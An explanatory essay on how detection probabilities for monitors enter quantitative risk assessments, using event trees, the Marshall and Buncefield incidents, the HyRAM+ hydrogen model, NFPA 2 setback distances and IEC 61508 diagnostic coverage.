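# Assumed detection probabilities for monitors in risk assessments, and when perfect detection can be assumed

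## Where a detection probability enters a risk calculation

A quantitative risk assessment is a numerical estimate of how often a system will do harm and how bad the harm will be. Engineers make these estimates for dams, reactors, pipelines and chemical plants, and regulators rely on them when deciding whether a plant may run. Teaching slides from Idaho National Laboratory give the usual starting point, which is that risk involves both the likelihood of an undesired event and the severity of its consequences.

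Most of these systems contain monitors. A monitor is any person, instrument or program whose task is to detect a failure or a forbidden act so that someone can respond. Examples include a gas sensor, a night watchman, and a program that reads through an AI agent's actions. Because early detection can prevent harm, the assessor needs a number for the detection probability, p, which is the chance that a monitor detects a given kind of event when it occurs. The miss probability, 1 − p, is the chance that it does not. The false alarm rate is how often the monitor reports an event when there is none. Perfect detection means that p is exactly 1.

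The detection probability p is often part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Anyone who accepts the argument also accepts the value of p, usually without seeing how the analyst arrived at it.

### A small event tree

Analysts usually set out the calculation as an event tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Event tree* describes a diagram that begins with a challenge to the plant and splits according to whether each system succeeds or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or core damage. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a chapter of guidance on dam and levee safety, explains how to calculate the probabilities. Each branch has a probability conditional on everything to its left having already happened. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to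 get the probability of that path, then adds the results for paths that lead to the same outcome.

People often overlook that p is conditional. It is the chance of noticing a fault given that the fault is present, so the fault's rarity should not affect the estimate. The Bureau's own example concerns internal erosion, in which water wears away a dam from the inside. The sequence starts with a flaw in the dam, continues through several stages of erosion to a branch labelled "Unsuccessful Intervention?", and ends in breach. Somebody has to see the erosion before anybody can intervene, so that branch combines the probability of detection with the chance that the repair works.

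A generic event tree can separate them. It starts with a fault and branches on whether the monitor detects it, whether the response to a detected fault works, and whether a working response comes in time. Suppose the response works for 98 per cent of detected faults, and 95 per cent of working responses are in time. The numbers of faults ending in harm, out of 10,000, are then as follows.

| Detection probability p | Missed | Detected, but the response fails | Response works, but too late | Total ending in harm |
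|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 180 | 441 | 1,621 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 485 | 783 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 490 | 690 |

If faults occur with frequency f, a monitor detects each one with probability p, and each missed fault does damage C, then the risk from missed faults is f × (1 − p) × C. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts this risk tenfold, because 1 − p falls from 0.10 to 0.01. In a plant with one such fault every ten years, the average time between missed faults would rise from 100 years to 1,000.

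Raising p from 0.99 to 1 removes the undetected branch from the calculation, along with its consequence, C. Suppose the analyst discovers that a missed fault would kill a thousand people, where the earlier estimate was one. At p = 0.99 the undetected risk rises a thousandfold, but at p = 1 it stays at zero. No other value of p makes the calculated risk independent of C, and for that reason alone perfect detection needs a stronger justification than 0.99 does.

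Even with perfect detection, 690 faults in 10,000 still end in harm. An assessor who treats "detected" as "prevented" leaves all of them out of the risk estimate. Chemical engineers try to avoid this error by using the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective system does not act when it is needed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines a demand as a plant condition or event that requires a protective system to act to prevent a hazard. In the first row of the table, the probability of failure on demand for the whole chain is about 0.16, compared with a miss probability of 0.10.

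### Looking, noticing, acting, and acting in time

A single entry for "detection" in a risk calculation can stand for four separate things: whether the monitor was covering the activity, whether it detected the problem, whether anyone acted, and whether the action came in time. Any one of these can fail even when the others work.

The simplest reason for a monitor to miss an event is that it is not connected or has been switched off. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) gives the example of a common safety device on a pressure vessel. When a transmitter senses that the liquid is low, a logic unit closes a valve before high-pressure gas can blow through into the equipment downstream. The usual calculation adds up the failure probabilities of those three components. But the transmitter senses nothing if a technician has left the small valve between it and the vessel closed, and the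 logic unit cannot shut anything while the bypass switch is on. Dowell therefore adds terms for these human errors. He reports that very few devices rated at the second or third grade of the industry's reliability scale can be expected to deliver more than the first, because their owners have not addressed such errors. He bases this on his experience as a consultant, without published counts, but the mechanism is clear without them. If a sensor detects 99 per cent of events while it is working but is in bypass 5 per cent of the time, its real detection probability is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, and its miss probability is about six times the 0.01 implied by its data sheet.

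In the Marshall oil spill of July 2010, an alarm signalled a leak more than 17 hours before staff acted to stop it. An Enbridge pipeline broke in a Michigan wetland at 5:58 p.m., in the last minutes of a planned shutdown. A severe leak alarm reached the control room within about five minutes, according to *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. An analyst attributed the alarm to column separation, a vapour bubble in the line, and it soon cleared, as these alarms do once the oil stops flowing. The next morning staff started the line twice more, attributed the new alarms to the same cause, and pumped in 81 per cent of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped. They learned of the rupture at 11:17 a.m., when a gas utility worker phoned to report oil on the ground, and began closing valves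 less than five minutes later.

The leak detector worked, and so did the valves once someone used them, but people misinterpreted the alarm and responded late. In a risk assessment with a single entry for "leak detected", this accident would have counted as a success.

IDHEAS-ECA, an NRC method for estimating human error, accounts for that kind of failure. It divides a human response into detection, understanding, decision, action and coordination between teams. Pc is the probability of failing at any of these, and Pt is the separate probability that the time needed exceeds the time available. The overall probability of error is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). If Pc is 0.02 and Pt is 0.05, this is 0.069, mostly from running out of time. In that case, an earlier alarm would reduce the probability of error more than better training in reading alarms would.

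### A probability for what, where, and by when

The detection probability p also depends on how much time is allowed for detection. Enbridge's leak alarms came in 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour versions, with the shortest for the largest leaks, so the system had no single detection probability. A slow leak could be very likely to be detected within two hours but very unlikely to be detected within five minutes. Which probability matters depends on how fast the oil does its damage.

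The probability of detection also depends on the conditions at the time. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety consultant, says in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that leak detection becomes many times more difficult when a line is not full of liquid. A figure measured on a full, steadily running pipeline would not apply to a shutdown or a restart, which is when the Marshall spill happened. Dowell gives the example of an overfilled tank spilling into the walled basin around it. Someone must see the spill and stop the flow before the basin fills up. Analysts tend to assume that an operator on his rounds will do this, but Dowell asks whether he will in the middle of the night or in a snowstorm.

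To be usable, a value of p must therefore be stated with its conditions, for example that it applies to leaks of at least a given size, in a full line, detected within ten minutes. Otherwise, two people can quote 0.95 for the same detector and mean different things.

The detection probability p also depends on the alarm setting, because a more sensitive setting raises p but causes more false alarms. For example, a meter might compare, once an hour, the oil entering a pipeline with the oil leaving it. When there is no leak, the readings follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one unit. A certain size of leak moves the average reading to three units and leaves the scatter unchanged. If the alarm sounds above three units, it catches only half of such leaks at the first reading, with about 12 false alarms a year. Lowering the setting to two units raises p to 0.84, with about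 200 false alarms a year. At one unit, p is 0.98, with nearly 1,400 false alarms a year. If a real leak occurs once in ten years, that is about 14,000 false alarms for each true one.

If the threshold is lowered until the alarm never stops, p is exactly 1 and the alarm is useless. Long before that point, staff become less likely to act on the alarms they notice, since a crew that has dismissed an alarm a thousand times will probably dismiss it again. The Marshall staff already had a harmless explanation, and they applied it to alarms across three shifts. A better instrument avoids this problem. If the scatter is halved, an alarm set midway between the normal reading and the leak reading catches 99.9 per cent of these leaks with a dozen false alarms a year. But a reader who is given p without the false alarm rate can't tell whether the owner bought a better instrument or just lowered the threshold.

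### Two monitors are sometimes one

Adding a second monitor can reduce the chance of missing an event. The two monitors' miss probabilities can be multiplied only if their misses are independent, meaning that the second monitor is no more likely to miss an event that the first has missed than any other event. In that case, two monitors that each miss 1 event in 1,000 would together miss 1 in a million.

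Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each monitor's misses have a shared origin, such as a common power supply or a technician who calibrates both wrongly. Then the pair misses about 1 event in 20,000, fifty times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. If all the misses have a shared origin, the pair misses 1 in 1,000 and the second monitor adds nothing. This is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several protections at once. Testing each monitor on its own will not reveal it, because each still misses exactly 1 in 1,000 in all these cases.

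The Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had this problem in December 2005. *Buncefield*, an account of the underlying causes by the regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes a petrol tank with a level gauge and a separate high-level switch. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. Three alarms at successive heights depended on the gauge reading, so none of them could sound. The switch should have shut off the flow by itself, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its check lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:01, injuring more than 40 people.

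The tank nominally had four alarms, but three relied on the same gauge and the fourth on a separate high-level switch. The same owner had let both the gauge and the switch deteriorate. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that staff had stopped logging the regular faults and that tanks had run for months without working high-level switches. Multiplying the failure rate of a good gauge by that of a good switch would greatly understate how likely both were to fail on the same night at a site run this way.

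AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines an independent protection layer as one that works unaffected by the initiating event or the action of any other layer. The gauge and the switch at Buncefield might have met this condition, since neither caused the other to fail. The definition also requires owners to maintain and audit each layer, and Buncefield clearly did not meet that requirement.

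Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can produce absurdly low probabilities. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes an assessment that put the probability of a mechanical containment system failing on demand at 10⁻⁷². The analysts had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, and twelve such failures at one in a million each give that figure. The paper also cites a review of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports that found common-cause failures in 11 per cent of them, counting only cases the reviewer could positively confirm. That percentage does not show how often analysts had overlooked the shared cause beforehand, because accident reports seldom refer back to the original risk assessment.

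### Who supplies the number

Operating experience rarely corrects a bad value of p. Rae and colleagues point out that if an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident are negligible evidence that it was right. In the benchmark exercises they review, teams working from the same source data commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude on the likelihood of the same accident, and sometimes by six. Rae and colleagues class invalid assumptions about the detectability of problems among the flaws that make an assessment invalid, which they rank as worse than inaccurate.

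The justification for the detection probability p depends on its source. An analyst drawing an event tree for a hydrogen leak may use a default value. In other assessments, p comes from a manufacturer's claim about self-tests, a trial, or an expert's best guess. A value of 1 is harder to justify than any of these, because no finite run of successes rules out a rare miss. Justifying it would take an argument about what engineers call the probability of perfection, the degree of confidence that a system contains no fault that could ever make it fail in its stated use.

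## Default values and the alternatives reviewers try

A default value is the number a risk model uses unless the analyst enters another. Defaults let analysts finish an assessment without measuring their own detector, and they make plants easier to compare. But a default meant for a typical site can end up in the assessment of an unusual one without anyone deciding that it applies.

HyRAM+, free software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, estimates the risk of death near hydrogen, natural gas and propane equipment. *Hydrogen Plus Other Alternative Fuels Risk Assessment Models (HyRAM+)* (Ehrhart, Hecht and Devin, 2025), the manual for version 6.0, gives a default probability of 0.9 for detecting and isolating a leak before it ignites. Isolating a leak means closing a valve that feeds it, so this single probability covers noticing the leak, acting on it and acting in time.

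### How HyRAM+ uses the 0.9

The program's event tree has four outcomes. If the equipment detects and isolates the leak, the outcome is a shutdown. Otherwise the gas may disperse without igniting, ignite at once as a jet fire, or ignite later as an explosion. Let *a* be the probability of immediate ignition and *b* the probability of delayed ignition. For a medium hydrogen leak, between 0.125 and 6.25 kilograms per second, the manual's defaults are *a* = 0.053 and *b* = 0.027. Its equations then reduce to these:

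| Outcome | Probability | Per 1,000 medium leaks, p = 0.9 | Per 1,000 medium leaks, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | p | 900 | 0 |
| Dispersal without ignition | (1 − p)(1 − a − b) | 92 | 920 |
| Jet fire | (1 − p) × a | 5.3 | 53 |
| Explosion | (1 − p) × b | 2.7 | 27 |

Most leaks disperse harmlessly even if nobody detects them. What the default does is cut the fires and explosions from 80 to 8.

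HyRAM+ repeats the calculation for five leak sizes, from 0.01 per cent of the pipe's cross-section to a complete break. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the yearly frequency of leaks of that size and by the chance that the outcome kills a person at a given spot. It assumes that shutdown and dispersal cause no deaths. Every remaining term contains the miss probability, 1 − p, so the calculated risk of death is proportional to it everywhere on the site.

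The factor 1 − p applies to immediate ignition as well as delayed ignition, which is hard to square with the word "immediate". A sensor needs time to register gas and a valve needs time to close, so a leak that ignites in its first moments will usually be burning before either has acted. If detection can prevent only the delayed ignitions, the probability that a leak ignites is *a* + (1 − p) × *b*. The difference is large:

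| Detection probability p | Ignited per 1,000 medium leaks, HyRAM+ equations | Ignited per 1,000, if detection prevents only delayed ignition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 54 |
| 1 | 0 | 53 |

At the default value, the two calculations differ by a factor of seven. For the largest leaks, those above 6.25 kilograms per second, the probability of immediate ignition is 0.23. If nothing can prevent those ignitions, no detector could isolate more than 77 per cent of these leaks in time, so a probability of 0.9 would be impossible.

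The tree also has no branch for a leak that someone isolates after it has caught fire. Including one would lower the estimated risk, because a shorter fire can save lives. How far these two simplifications offset each other depends on the site.

### What the 0.9 rests on

In the manual, Ehrhart and colleagues write that the figure accounts for ventilation, sensor placement, leak location, and whether the sensor and isolation valve work when needed. They do not give a separate value for each factor.

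HyRAM+ also has a default probability of 0.002 that a solenoid valve on a fuel dispenser fails to close. If an isolation valve is about as reliable, valve failures account for only about 2 per cent of the misses that a default of 0.9 allows, and the rest must come from the sensor or from gas that never reaches it. The 0.9 is therefore largely a judgement about sensors, where they are and how the air moves around them, all of which differ a great deal between an open yard and a closed shed.

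Some of the program's defaults give clues to the data behind them. For the chance that a driver pulls away with the hose still attached, the manual gives a beta distribution, a standard way of expressing uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 31.5 and 610,384.5. A common Bayesian calculation would yield these parameters after 31 such drive-offs in 610,415 fuellings. The average is about 5 in 100,000, and the second parameter gives a reader some idea of how much experience supports it, whereas the 0.9 comes with no count or distribution.

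The only source cited for the 0.9 is the 2015 manual for the program's first version, *Methodology for assessing the safety of Hydrogen Systems*. In it, Groth, Hecht and Reynolds describe the software as combining validated models of hydrogen behaviour with generic data for hydrogen installations. A trial of gas detectors would have been a more useful source than the manual for an earlier version of the same tool.

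Sandia has kept the detection figure from 2015 but has since revised other defaults. For example, the program's default for how long people stay exposed to a fire's heat was 60 seconds up to version 4.1 and is now 30.

The manual also uses a single default detection probability, 0.9, for all five leak sizes, although the largest hole has 10,000 times the area of the smallest. A pinhole leak might never produce enough gas to trip a sensor. A complete break would trip it quickly, but the gas is also much more likely to ignite first. There is no obvious reason for the probability to be the same in both cases.

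HyRAM+ adds releases at the fuel dispenser to the largest leak size and sends them through the same event tree. Some of these releases occur because the dispenser's shutoff valves did not close, for instance after they all lost their connection to the sensors. The program still treats nine in ten of these shutdown failures as detected and isolated, which makes sense only if there is another valve upstream with a working sensor. This is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two alarms whose failures share a cause. At the default settings, the effect on the total is small because shutdown failures make up only about one in twenty dispenser releases.

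Ehrhart and colleagues warn that the right value can vary significantly with the system, and they tell the analyst to decide whether the default is appropriate. This advice is sensible, but they give no method for choosing another value. An analyst with two sensors in a draughty building would learn that the default of 0.9 may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

### A lower figure for the fire code

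The US National Fire Protection Association's Hydrogen Technologies Code (NFPA 2) sets the minimum distance between a large liquid-hydrogen tank and the property lines, people and buildings around it. Those distances had long lacked a well-documented basis, according to *Technical Justifications for Liquid Hydrogen Exposure Distances* (Ehrhart, Hecht and Schroeder, 2023), the report on the analysis behind the code's 2023 edition.

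Sandia's analysts had not yet decided how much credit to give detection when they presented their early plans to an NFPA task group. *Estimation of Liquid Hydrogen Component Leak Frequencies* (Ehrhart and Brooks, 2020) listed detection credit among the inputs with the question "Should any be assumed?" The analysts later chose a nominal detection probability of 0.50. They did the calculation in HyRAM+, but their nominal miss probability of 0.50 was five times the 0.10 implied by the program's default detection probability of 0.90.

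They also tried 0.00 and 0.95 in place of the nominal value to see how far the result depends on it. They describe these alternatives as bounds, meaning values at the edge of what the analyst thinks possible. The report explains what the three numbers represent, but it does not derive any of them from the performance of real detectors.

The analysis began with a representative storage system of 69 components, most of them valves. The analysts calculated the yearly risk of death for one person standing directly in line with a leak, at various distances. They treated a risk of 2 deaths per 100,000 years of exposure as acceptable, partly because they thought it consistent with the risk at existing petrol stations. For the representative system, the risk fell to that level at 13.6 metres.

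A distance calculated this way depends heavily on the details of the system, so it is awkward to write into a code. The analysts therefore looked for a single leak, with no probabilities attached, whose effects would reach just as far. The effects were a hydrogen concentration of 8 per cent, a certain intensity of heat, and a blast pressure of 1 pound per square inch. For each pipe size, they kept the smallest hole that any of these limits required and expressed it as a percentage of the pipe's cross-section.

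The analysts then repeated the exercise with different inputs, changing one at a time. *Risk Sensitivity Study as the Basis for Risk-Informed Consequence-Based Setback Distances*, by Ehrhart, Schroeder and Hecht, reports that 21 of the 26 cases stayed below 5 per cent for every pipe size. The analysts chose a 5 per cent leak as the basis for the code, which gives a minimum distance of 14.5 metres from the property line for a typical 1.5-inch pipe at 60 to 120 pounds per square inch.

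All five cases above 5 per cent came from assumptions other than the detection credit. Two assumed that the escaping hydrogen would detonate, which experimenters had not observed in outdoor releases. One assumed that very cold liquid would reach the hole without warming up, which experimenters had struggled to make happen. Another doubled the time people spend exposed to heat, and the last used the Tsao and Perry burn model, which includes infrared radiation. The analysts judged all five unrealistic.

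The analysts' reasons for rejecting detonation and very cold liquid look strong because they come from experiments with hydrogen. The other exclusions are more debatable. The doubled exposure time was 60 seconds, which was the default in the version of HyRAM+ they were using. The Tsao and Perry model is one of two that an earlier paper had recommended for hydrogen. The analysts may well have been right to exclude both, but analysts can reclassify a standard value as unrealistic without any new measurement of the plant.

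### What the detection alternatives changed

The 2023 report shows the distance for each case in a bar chart and lists the equivalent leak sizes in a table. The leak sizes for the detection credit are as follows.

| Detection probability p | Calculated risk, compared with nominal | Equivalent leak, 1.55-inch pipe | Equivalent leak, 2.8-inch pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1.69% | 2.88% |
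| 0.50 (nominal) | 1 | 1.44% | 2.56% |
| 0.95 | one-tenth | 0.47% | 1.46% |

The reach of a leak grows roughly in proportion to the diameter of the hole. On that basis, the 13.6 metres in the nominal case would become about 15 metres with no detection and about 8 metres with a detection probability of 0.95. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that removing detection would increase the reach much less than a very good detector would reduce it.

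The leak sizes at p = 0 are identical to those for twice as many components and for doubled ignition probabilities, as expected, since each of those changes doubles the calculated risk. Halving the acceptable risk should have the same effect on the distance, but the table repeats the nominal leak sizes for that case, probably by mistake. Correcting this would not affect the choice of 5 per cent, because the corrected values would be those in the top row above.

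Detection looks like a fairly minor input here partly because the analysts started from a detection probability of 0.50. Lowering it to 0 only doubles the miss probability. If they had started from the software default of 0.9, lowering it to 0 would have raised the miss probability tenfold, and the same detector would have seemed far more important.

Changing one input at a time also leaves combinations untested. Ehrhart and colleagues thought combining several extreme inputs would be impractical and misleading, but they accept that later work could try realistic combinations. The published values allow a rough estimate. On the widest pipe, changing only the burn model, to one that allows for clothing, gives a leak size of 4.4 per cent. If removing detection raised this by the same proportion as in the nominal case, the result would be 4.9 per cent, and one more unfavourable input could take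 it over the limit.

Leak frequency is more uncertain than detection probability. Ehrhart and Brooks's preliminary figures for liquefied natural gas equipment give the frequency of a complete compressor break as between about 6 in a million and 0.7 per year, with 90 per cent confidence. The final study used other data and varied leak frequency only by a factor of two, by changing the number of components. A true frequency ten times higher than assumed would cancel the benefit of raising the detection probability, p, from 0.50 to 0.95.

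### Zero as a test of the conclusion

Setting p to zero requires no evidence that the detector is useless, because the aim is to test whether the conclusion depends on the detector. Dam engineers similarly estimate the chance of failure with and without intervention. In the hydrogen study, even the widest pipe had an equivalent leak of 2.88 per cent at p = 0, well below 5 per cent. Someone who distrusts the 0.50 can therefore set it to zero and still accept the leak size in the code, if the other inputs are acceptable.

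If a tank is allowed closer to its neighbours because it has a leak detector, however, their safety does depend on p. The analysts considered allowing this for tanks with automatic shutoff valves, which cut off the hydrogen when a sensor detects a leak, and found several plausible benefits. In one model, 30 to 60 seconds of exposure to the heat level the code uses for people on the site gives a 6 to 60 per cent chance of death. Stopping the fire within 15 seconds would reduce that chance to about zero. At the higher heat level the code uses for structures, nearby building materials would take at least 200 seconds to ignite, so a valve could act in time to stop a fire from spreading.

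But hydrogen left in the pipe between the valve and the hole would keep burning after the valve closed. Ehrhart and colleagues also could not say how much a shorter leak would reduce the chance of ignition, since hydrogen ignites easily and sometimes without any outside source. They concluded that they could not yet quantify the benefit for all the relevant hazards. The 2023 code requires automatic shutoff on large liquid-hydrogen tanks at public refuelling stations but does not allow a shorter distance in return.

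The NFPA committee did allow a 50 per cent cut in the distances for hydrogen gas when a barrier wall was used. An earlier analysis, using experiments and simulations, had supported cutting them by as much as 66 per cent. A wall works without detecting anything, and researchers had measured how much heat and pressure it blocks.

This approach seems right, because the analysts used an unsupported detection probability of 0.50 where the conclusion would have held without it, and gave no credit for detection where people's safety would have depended on the number.

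### Certainty as a bound and as an assumption

The NFPA study's alternative values for the detection probability were 0 and 0.95. Its method finds the distance at which the risk falls to 2 in 100,000 per year, which would not have worked with p = 1 because the risk would be zero everywhere. A tank one metre from a school would appear as safe as one in an empty field. HyRAM+ might not calculate the fire at all, since version 6.0 skips consequence calculations when zero risk makes them unnecessary.

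Assuming perfect detection can still be useful as a best-case bound, even if no perfect detector exists. Suppose a plant has one medium leak every ten years and a detection probability, p, of 0.9. Under the HyRAM+ equations, 8 leaks in 1,000 ignite, or one every 1,250 years. Setting p to 1 removes these ignitions, so better detection can prevent at most one every 1,250 years. The owner might decide to spend the money on better valves instead.

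Nuclear risk analysts routinely make this kind of comparison for plant components. They divide the calculated risk by the risk that would remain if a component never failed, and call the result that component's risk reduction worth. For leak detection in HyRAM+, the ratio would be infinite, because all the calculated deaths come from leaks that the equipment fails to isolate. No real detector could prevent every death from hydrogen fires, so an infinite ratio suggests that the model omits something, such as leaks that ignite before a valve can close.

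Using p = 1 as a working assumption is different, because the plant's design then relies on it. The assumption can be implicit, as when a formula for periodic tests has no term for the faults that the tests miss. The failure data in HyRAM+ are evidence against it. If a single isolation valve fails to close on 2 of every 1,000 demands, p cannot exceed 0.998 even with a flawless sensor. The manual's dispenser has three solenoid valves, all of which must fail before gas escapes. Independent failures of all three would occur only 8 times in a billion, but the manual adds a common-cause probability of 1.28 in 10,000, which would limit p to about 0.9999. At any value below 1, the calculated risk still rises as the tank moves closer to people.

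An analyst can calculate the detection probability a design needs instead of assuming perfect detection. In the NFPA study's nominal case, the risk at 13.6 metres is 2 in 100,000 per year with a detection probability (p) of 0.50, so it must be 4 in 100,000 with no detection. A p of 0.50 is therefore enough to meet a limit of 2 in 100,000 per year at that distance. If the risk without detection were 1 in 500 per year at some spot closer to the tank, meeting the same limit would require a miss probability of no more than 0.01, so p would have to be at least 0.99. The analyst could then check whether test evidence supports that value.

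### What a replacement value needs

The HyRAM+ manual leaves it to the analyst to justify a different value. One way is to split the number into its parts. Suppose airflow calculations suggest that gas reaches a sensor soon enough in 95 per cent of leaks. If the sensor works 98 per cent of the time and the valve closes 99.8 per cent of the time, p is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.93. These figures are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. A reviewer can then challenge each part separately, which is impossible with a single value of 0.9.

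The NFPA's technical committee asked for the analysis behind the new distances to be well documented, retrievable, repeatable and revisable, with independent verification and models checked against experiments. Ehrhart and colleagues point out that these are not formal criteria for changing the code, but they are a reasonable standard for anyone who replaces a default.

The default detection probability of 0.50 meets the first four criteria. It appears in a public report, and the software is free, so anyone can rerun the calculation with another value. It does less well on verification. Two companies, Air Products and Chart Industries, compared some of their own calculations with Sandia's, and the analysts checked their models of hydrogen flow, dispersal, flame heat and blast pressure against experiments. None of those experiments tested whether a gas detector would detect the leak. Anyone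 who wanted a shorter distance based on a detection probability of 0.95 would have to supply that test.

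## Coverage claims for automatic self-tests and periodic tests

A gas detector can fail without anyone noticing, because if its sensor dies it reads zero, just as a working detector does when no gas is present. Designers build in automatic self-tests, which may run every few seconds, and owners have technicians test the device by hand, perhaps once a year. Neither kind of test finds every fault, and the share of faults that a test finds is called its coverage.

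Makers of safety equipment usually defend their coverage figures under IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for safety systems that use electrical or electronic parts. Railways, process plants and machine builders have their own standards derived from it. All of these standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level. For functions that are rarely needed, such as emergency shutdown, the probability of failure on demand must be below 1 in 10 at level 1, 1 in 100 at level 2, 1 in 1,000 at level 3 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4. No level is defined for a function that never fails. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, notes that the approach implicitly treats zero risk as impossible.

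The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for a third edition. IEC's draft of the new hardware part adds requirements on diagnostic functions. The method for claiming coverage dates from the first edition, and IEC (1999) is the final draft of that edition's hardware part.

### Diagnostic coverage as a ratio of failure rates

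Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. A dangerous failure is one that can stop the device from acting when it is needed. A failure that merely shuts the plant down for no reason counts as safe. Suppose a gas detector has three kinds of dangerous failure, with these illustrative rates:

| Dangerous failure | Failures per billion hours | Share that self-tests detect | Detected failures per billion hours |
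|---|---|---|---|
| Output freezes | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Reading drifts too low | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| Dirt blocks the gas inlet | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 74% | 740 |

The coverage is 74 per cent. If the maker excludes a blocked inlet from the analysis, on the grounds that keeping the inlet clean is the owner's job, the same detector's coverage becomes 740 out of 800, or 92.5 per cent.

Exclusions of this kind are common, according to *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers' analyses often claim failure rates ten or more times lower than those seen in operation. They blame optimistic coverage figures, wrongly classified failures, and the omission of failures that a manufacturer can attribute to how the owner runs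 the plant. IEC 61508 allows that last omission because it requires a number only for random hardware failures, which come from natural wear. Designers deal with design errors and mistakes in installation or maintenance through good practice instead. Hauge and colleagues argue for quantifying these failures too, since they can dominate the total.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) also restricts the ratio to components with constant failure rates, which suits electronics better than valves, because valves wear. If a valve's self-test detects electrical faults but not wear, the test's coverage falls as the valve ages, and a single percentage on a certificate can't show that decline.

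Diagnostic coverage is the probability that a self-test finds a fault in the detector. It is different from the detection probability, p, which is the probability that the detector detects gas. A detector with 99 per cent coverage still has a p of zero if it is mounted where the gas never reaches it.

### What a designer must show for 60, 90 or 99 per cent

The 1999 draft has three classes of diagnostic coverage: low (60 per cent), medium (90 per cent) and high (99 per cent). To claim one of them, the designer starts with a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the components, the ways each can fail, and what each failure would do to the safety function without self-tests. The designer takes the failure rates from a recognised industry source or, preferably, from the same application. The designer then estimates what fraction of each component's dangerous failures the self-tests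 detect, and adds up the rates as in the gas detector example.

Those fractions are where optimism could creep in, so the draft restricts them in two ways. It lists the faults that a self-test must at least detect for each class. For a sensor, a claim of 60 per cent requires detecting an output stuck at one value, and a claim of 90 per cent adds broken connections, short circuits, drift and oscillation. The draft also gives the highest class that each test technique can normally support:

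| Part under test | Low (60%) | Medium (90%) | High (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Parity bit | "Walk-path" memory test | Error-correcting code, or two memories compared |
| Program sequence | Watchdog timer without a time window | Watchdog timer with a time window | Checks on both timing and logical order |
| Sensor | Monitoring of the analogue signal | On-line monitoring, if the function is in frequent or continuous use | Test signal, or comparison with a reference sensor |

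The differences in claimed coverage mostly make sense. A parity bit records whether a stored word contains an odd or even number of ones, so it reveals one wrong bit but misses two. A watchdog timer intervenes when a program fails to report on time. Without a time window, it detects a program that runs too slowly but not one that runs too fast.

For sensors, however, the same faults are listed for 99 per cent coverage as for 90 per cent. The higher figure therefore depends on the choice of technique and the designer's own estimates, although it means a tenfold cut in undetected failures.

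Some of the conditions on these techniques matter more than the percentages. Comparing two sensors can be classed as high coverage only if their readings change between one self-test and the next. On a steady process, two pressure sensors will agree even if one of them has been stuck for a week. IEC also warns that on-line monitoring generally achieves low coverage or none in systems that rarely have to act. Equipment that guards against rare accidents normally sits idle, and a shutdown valve that has stood open for a year gives no sign of whether it can still close.

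A designer may use a technique that isn't in the tables if there is evidence for the coverage claimed. Engineers can get this evidence by fault insertion, which means breaking a connection or shorting two pins and recording whether the self-test reports it. The draft rates this as more effective when done on individual components than on larger units. Engineers can also simulate faults on a computer model, down to single transistors. Observing the self-test's response by either method is better than estimating it, but covers only the faults that somebody thought to insert.

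Field data can also support the analysis if the statistical confidence is at least 70 per cent. This minimum is lenient, because a bound calculated at 70 per cent confidence may be too favourable three times in ten.

### The components that can reach 100 per cent

In one place, the draft accepts that self-tests may detect 100 per cent of open-circuit and short-circuit failures in simple components such as resistors, capacitors and transistors. This is believable because the claim covers only those two kinds of failure and not, for example, a resistor whose value has drifted by a few per cent. A broken resistor passes no current and a shorted one passes too much, so a circuit that measures the current can detect both.

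Designers can also leave certain faults out of one part of the analysis, the count of how many faults a system can survive, if they show that the fault is very unlikely relative to the required reliability and document why. The draft's example is a mechanical linkage designed and built so that failure is very unlikely. Claiming that a fault won't occur requires different evidence from claiming that a monitor would detect it.

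This allowance does not extend to complex components. IEC states that nobody can list every physical cause of failure in complex hardware, partly because the link between faults and failures is often hard to trace. For the part of a processor that carries out instructions, the entry under 99 per cent reads "No definite failure assumption", so there is no fixed list of faults to check a self-test against. Without a complete list, nobody can show that the self-test detects every fault.

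### How coverage limits the safety level

Coverage affects the safety level in two ways. Better self-tests leave fewer hidden failures, which lowers the calculated probability of failure on demand. Coverage also helps set the maximum level that a designer may claim, whatever the calculated probability.

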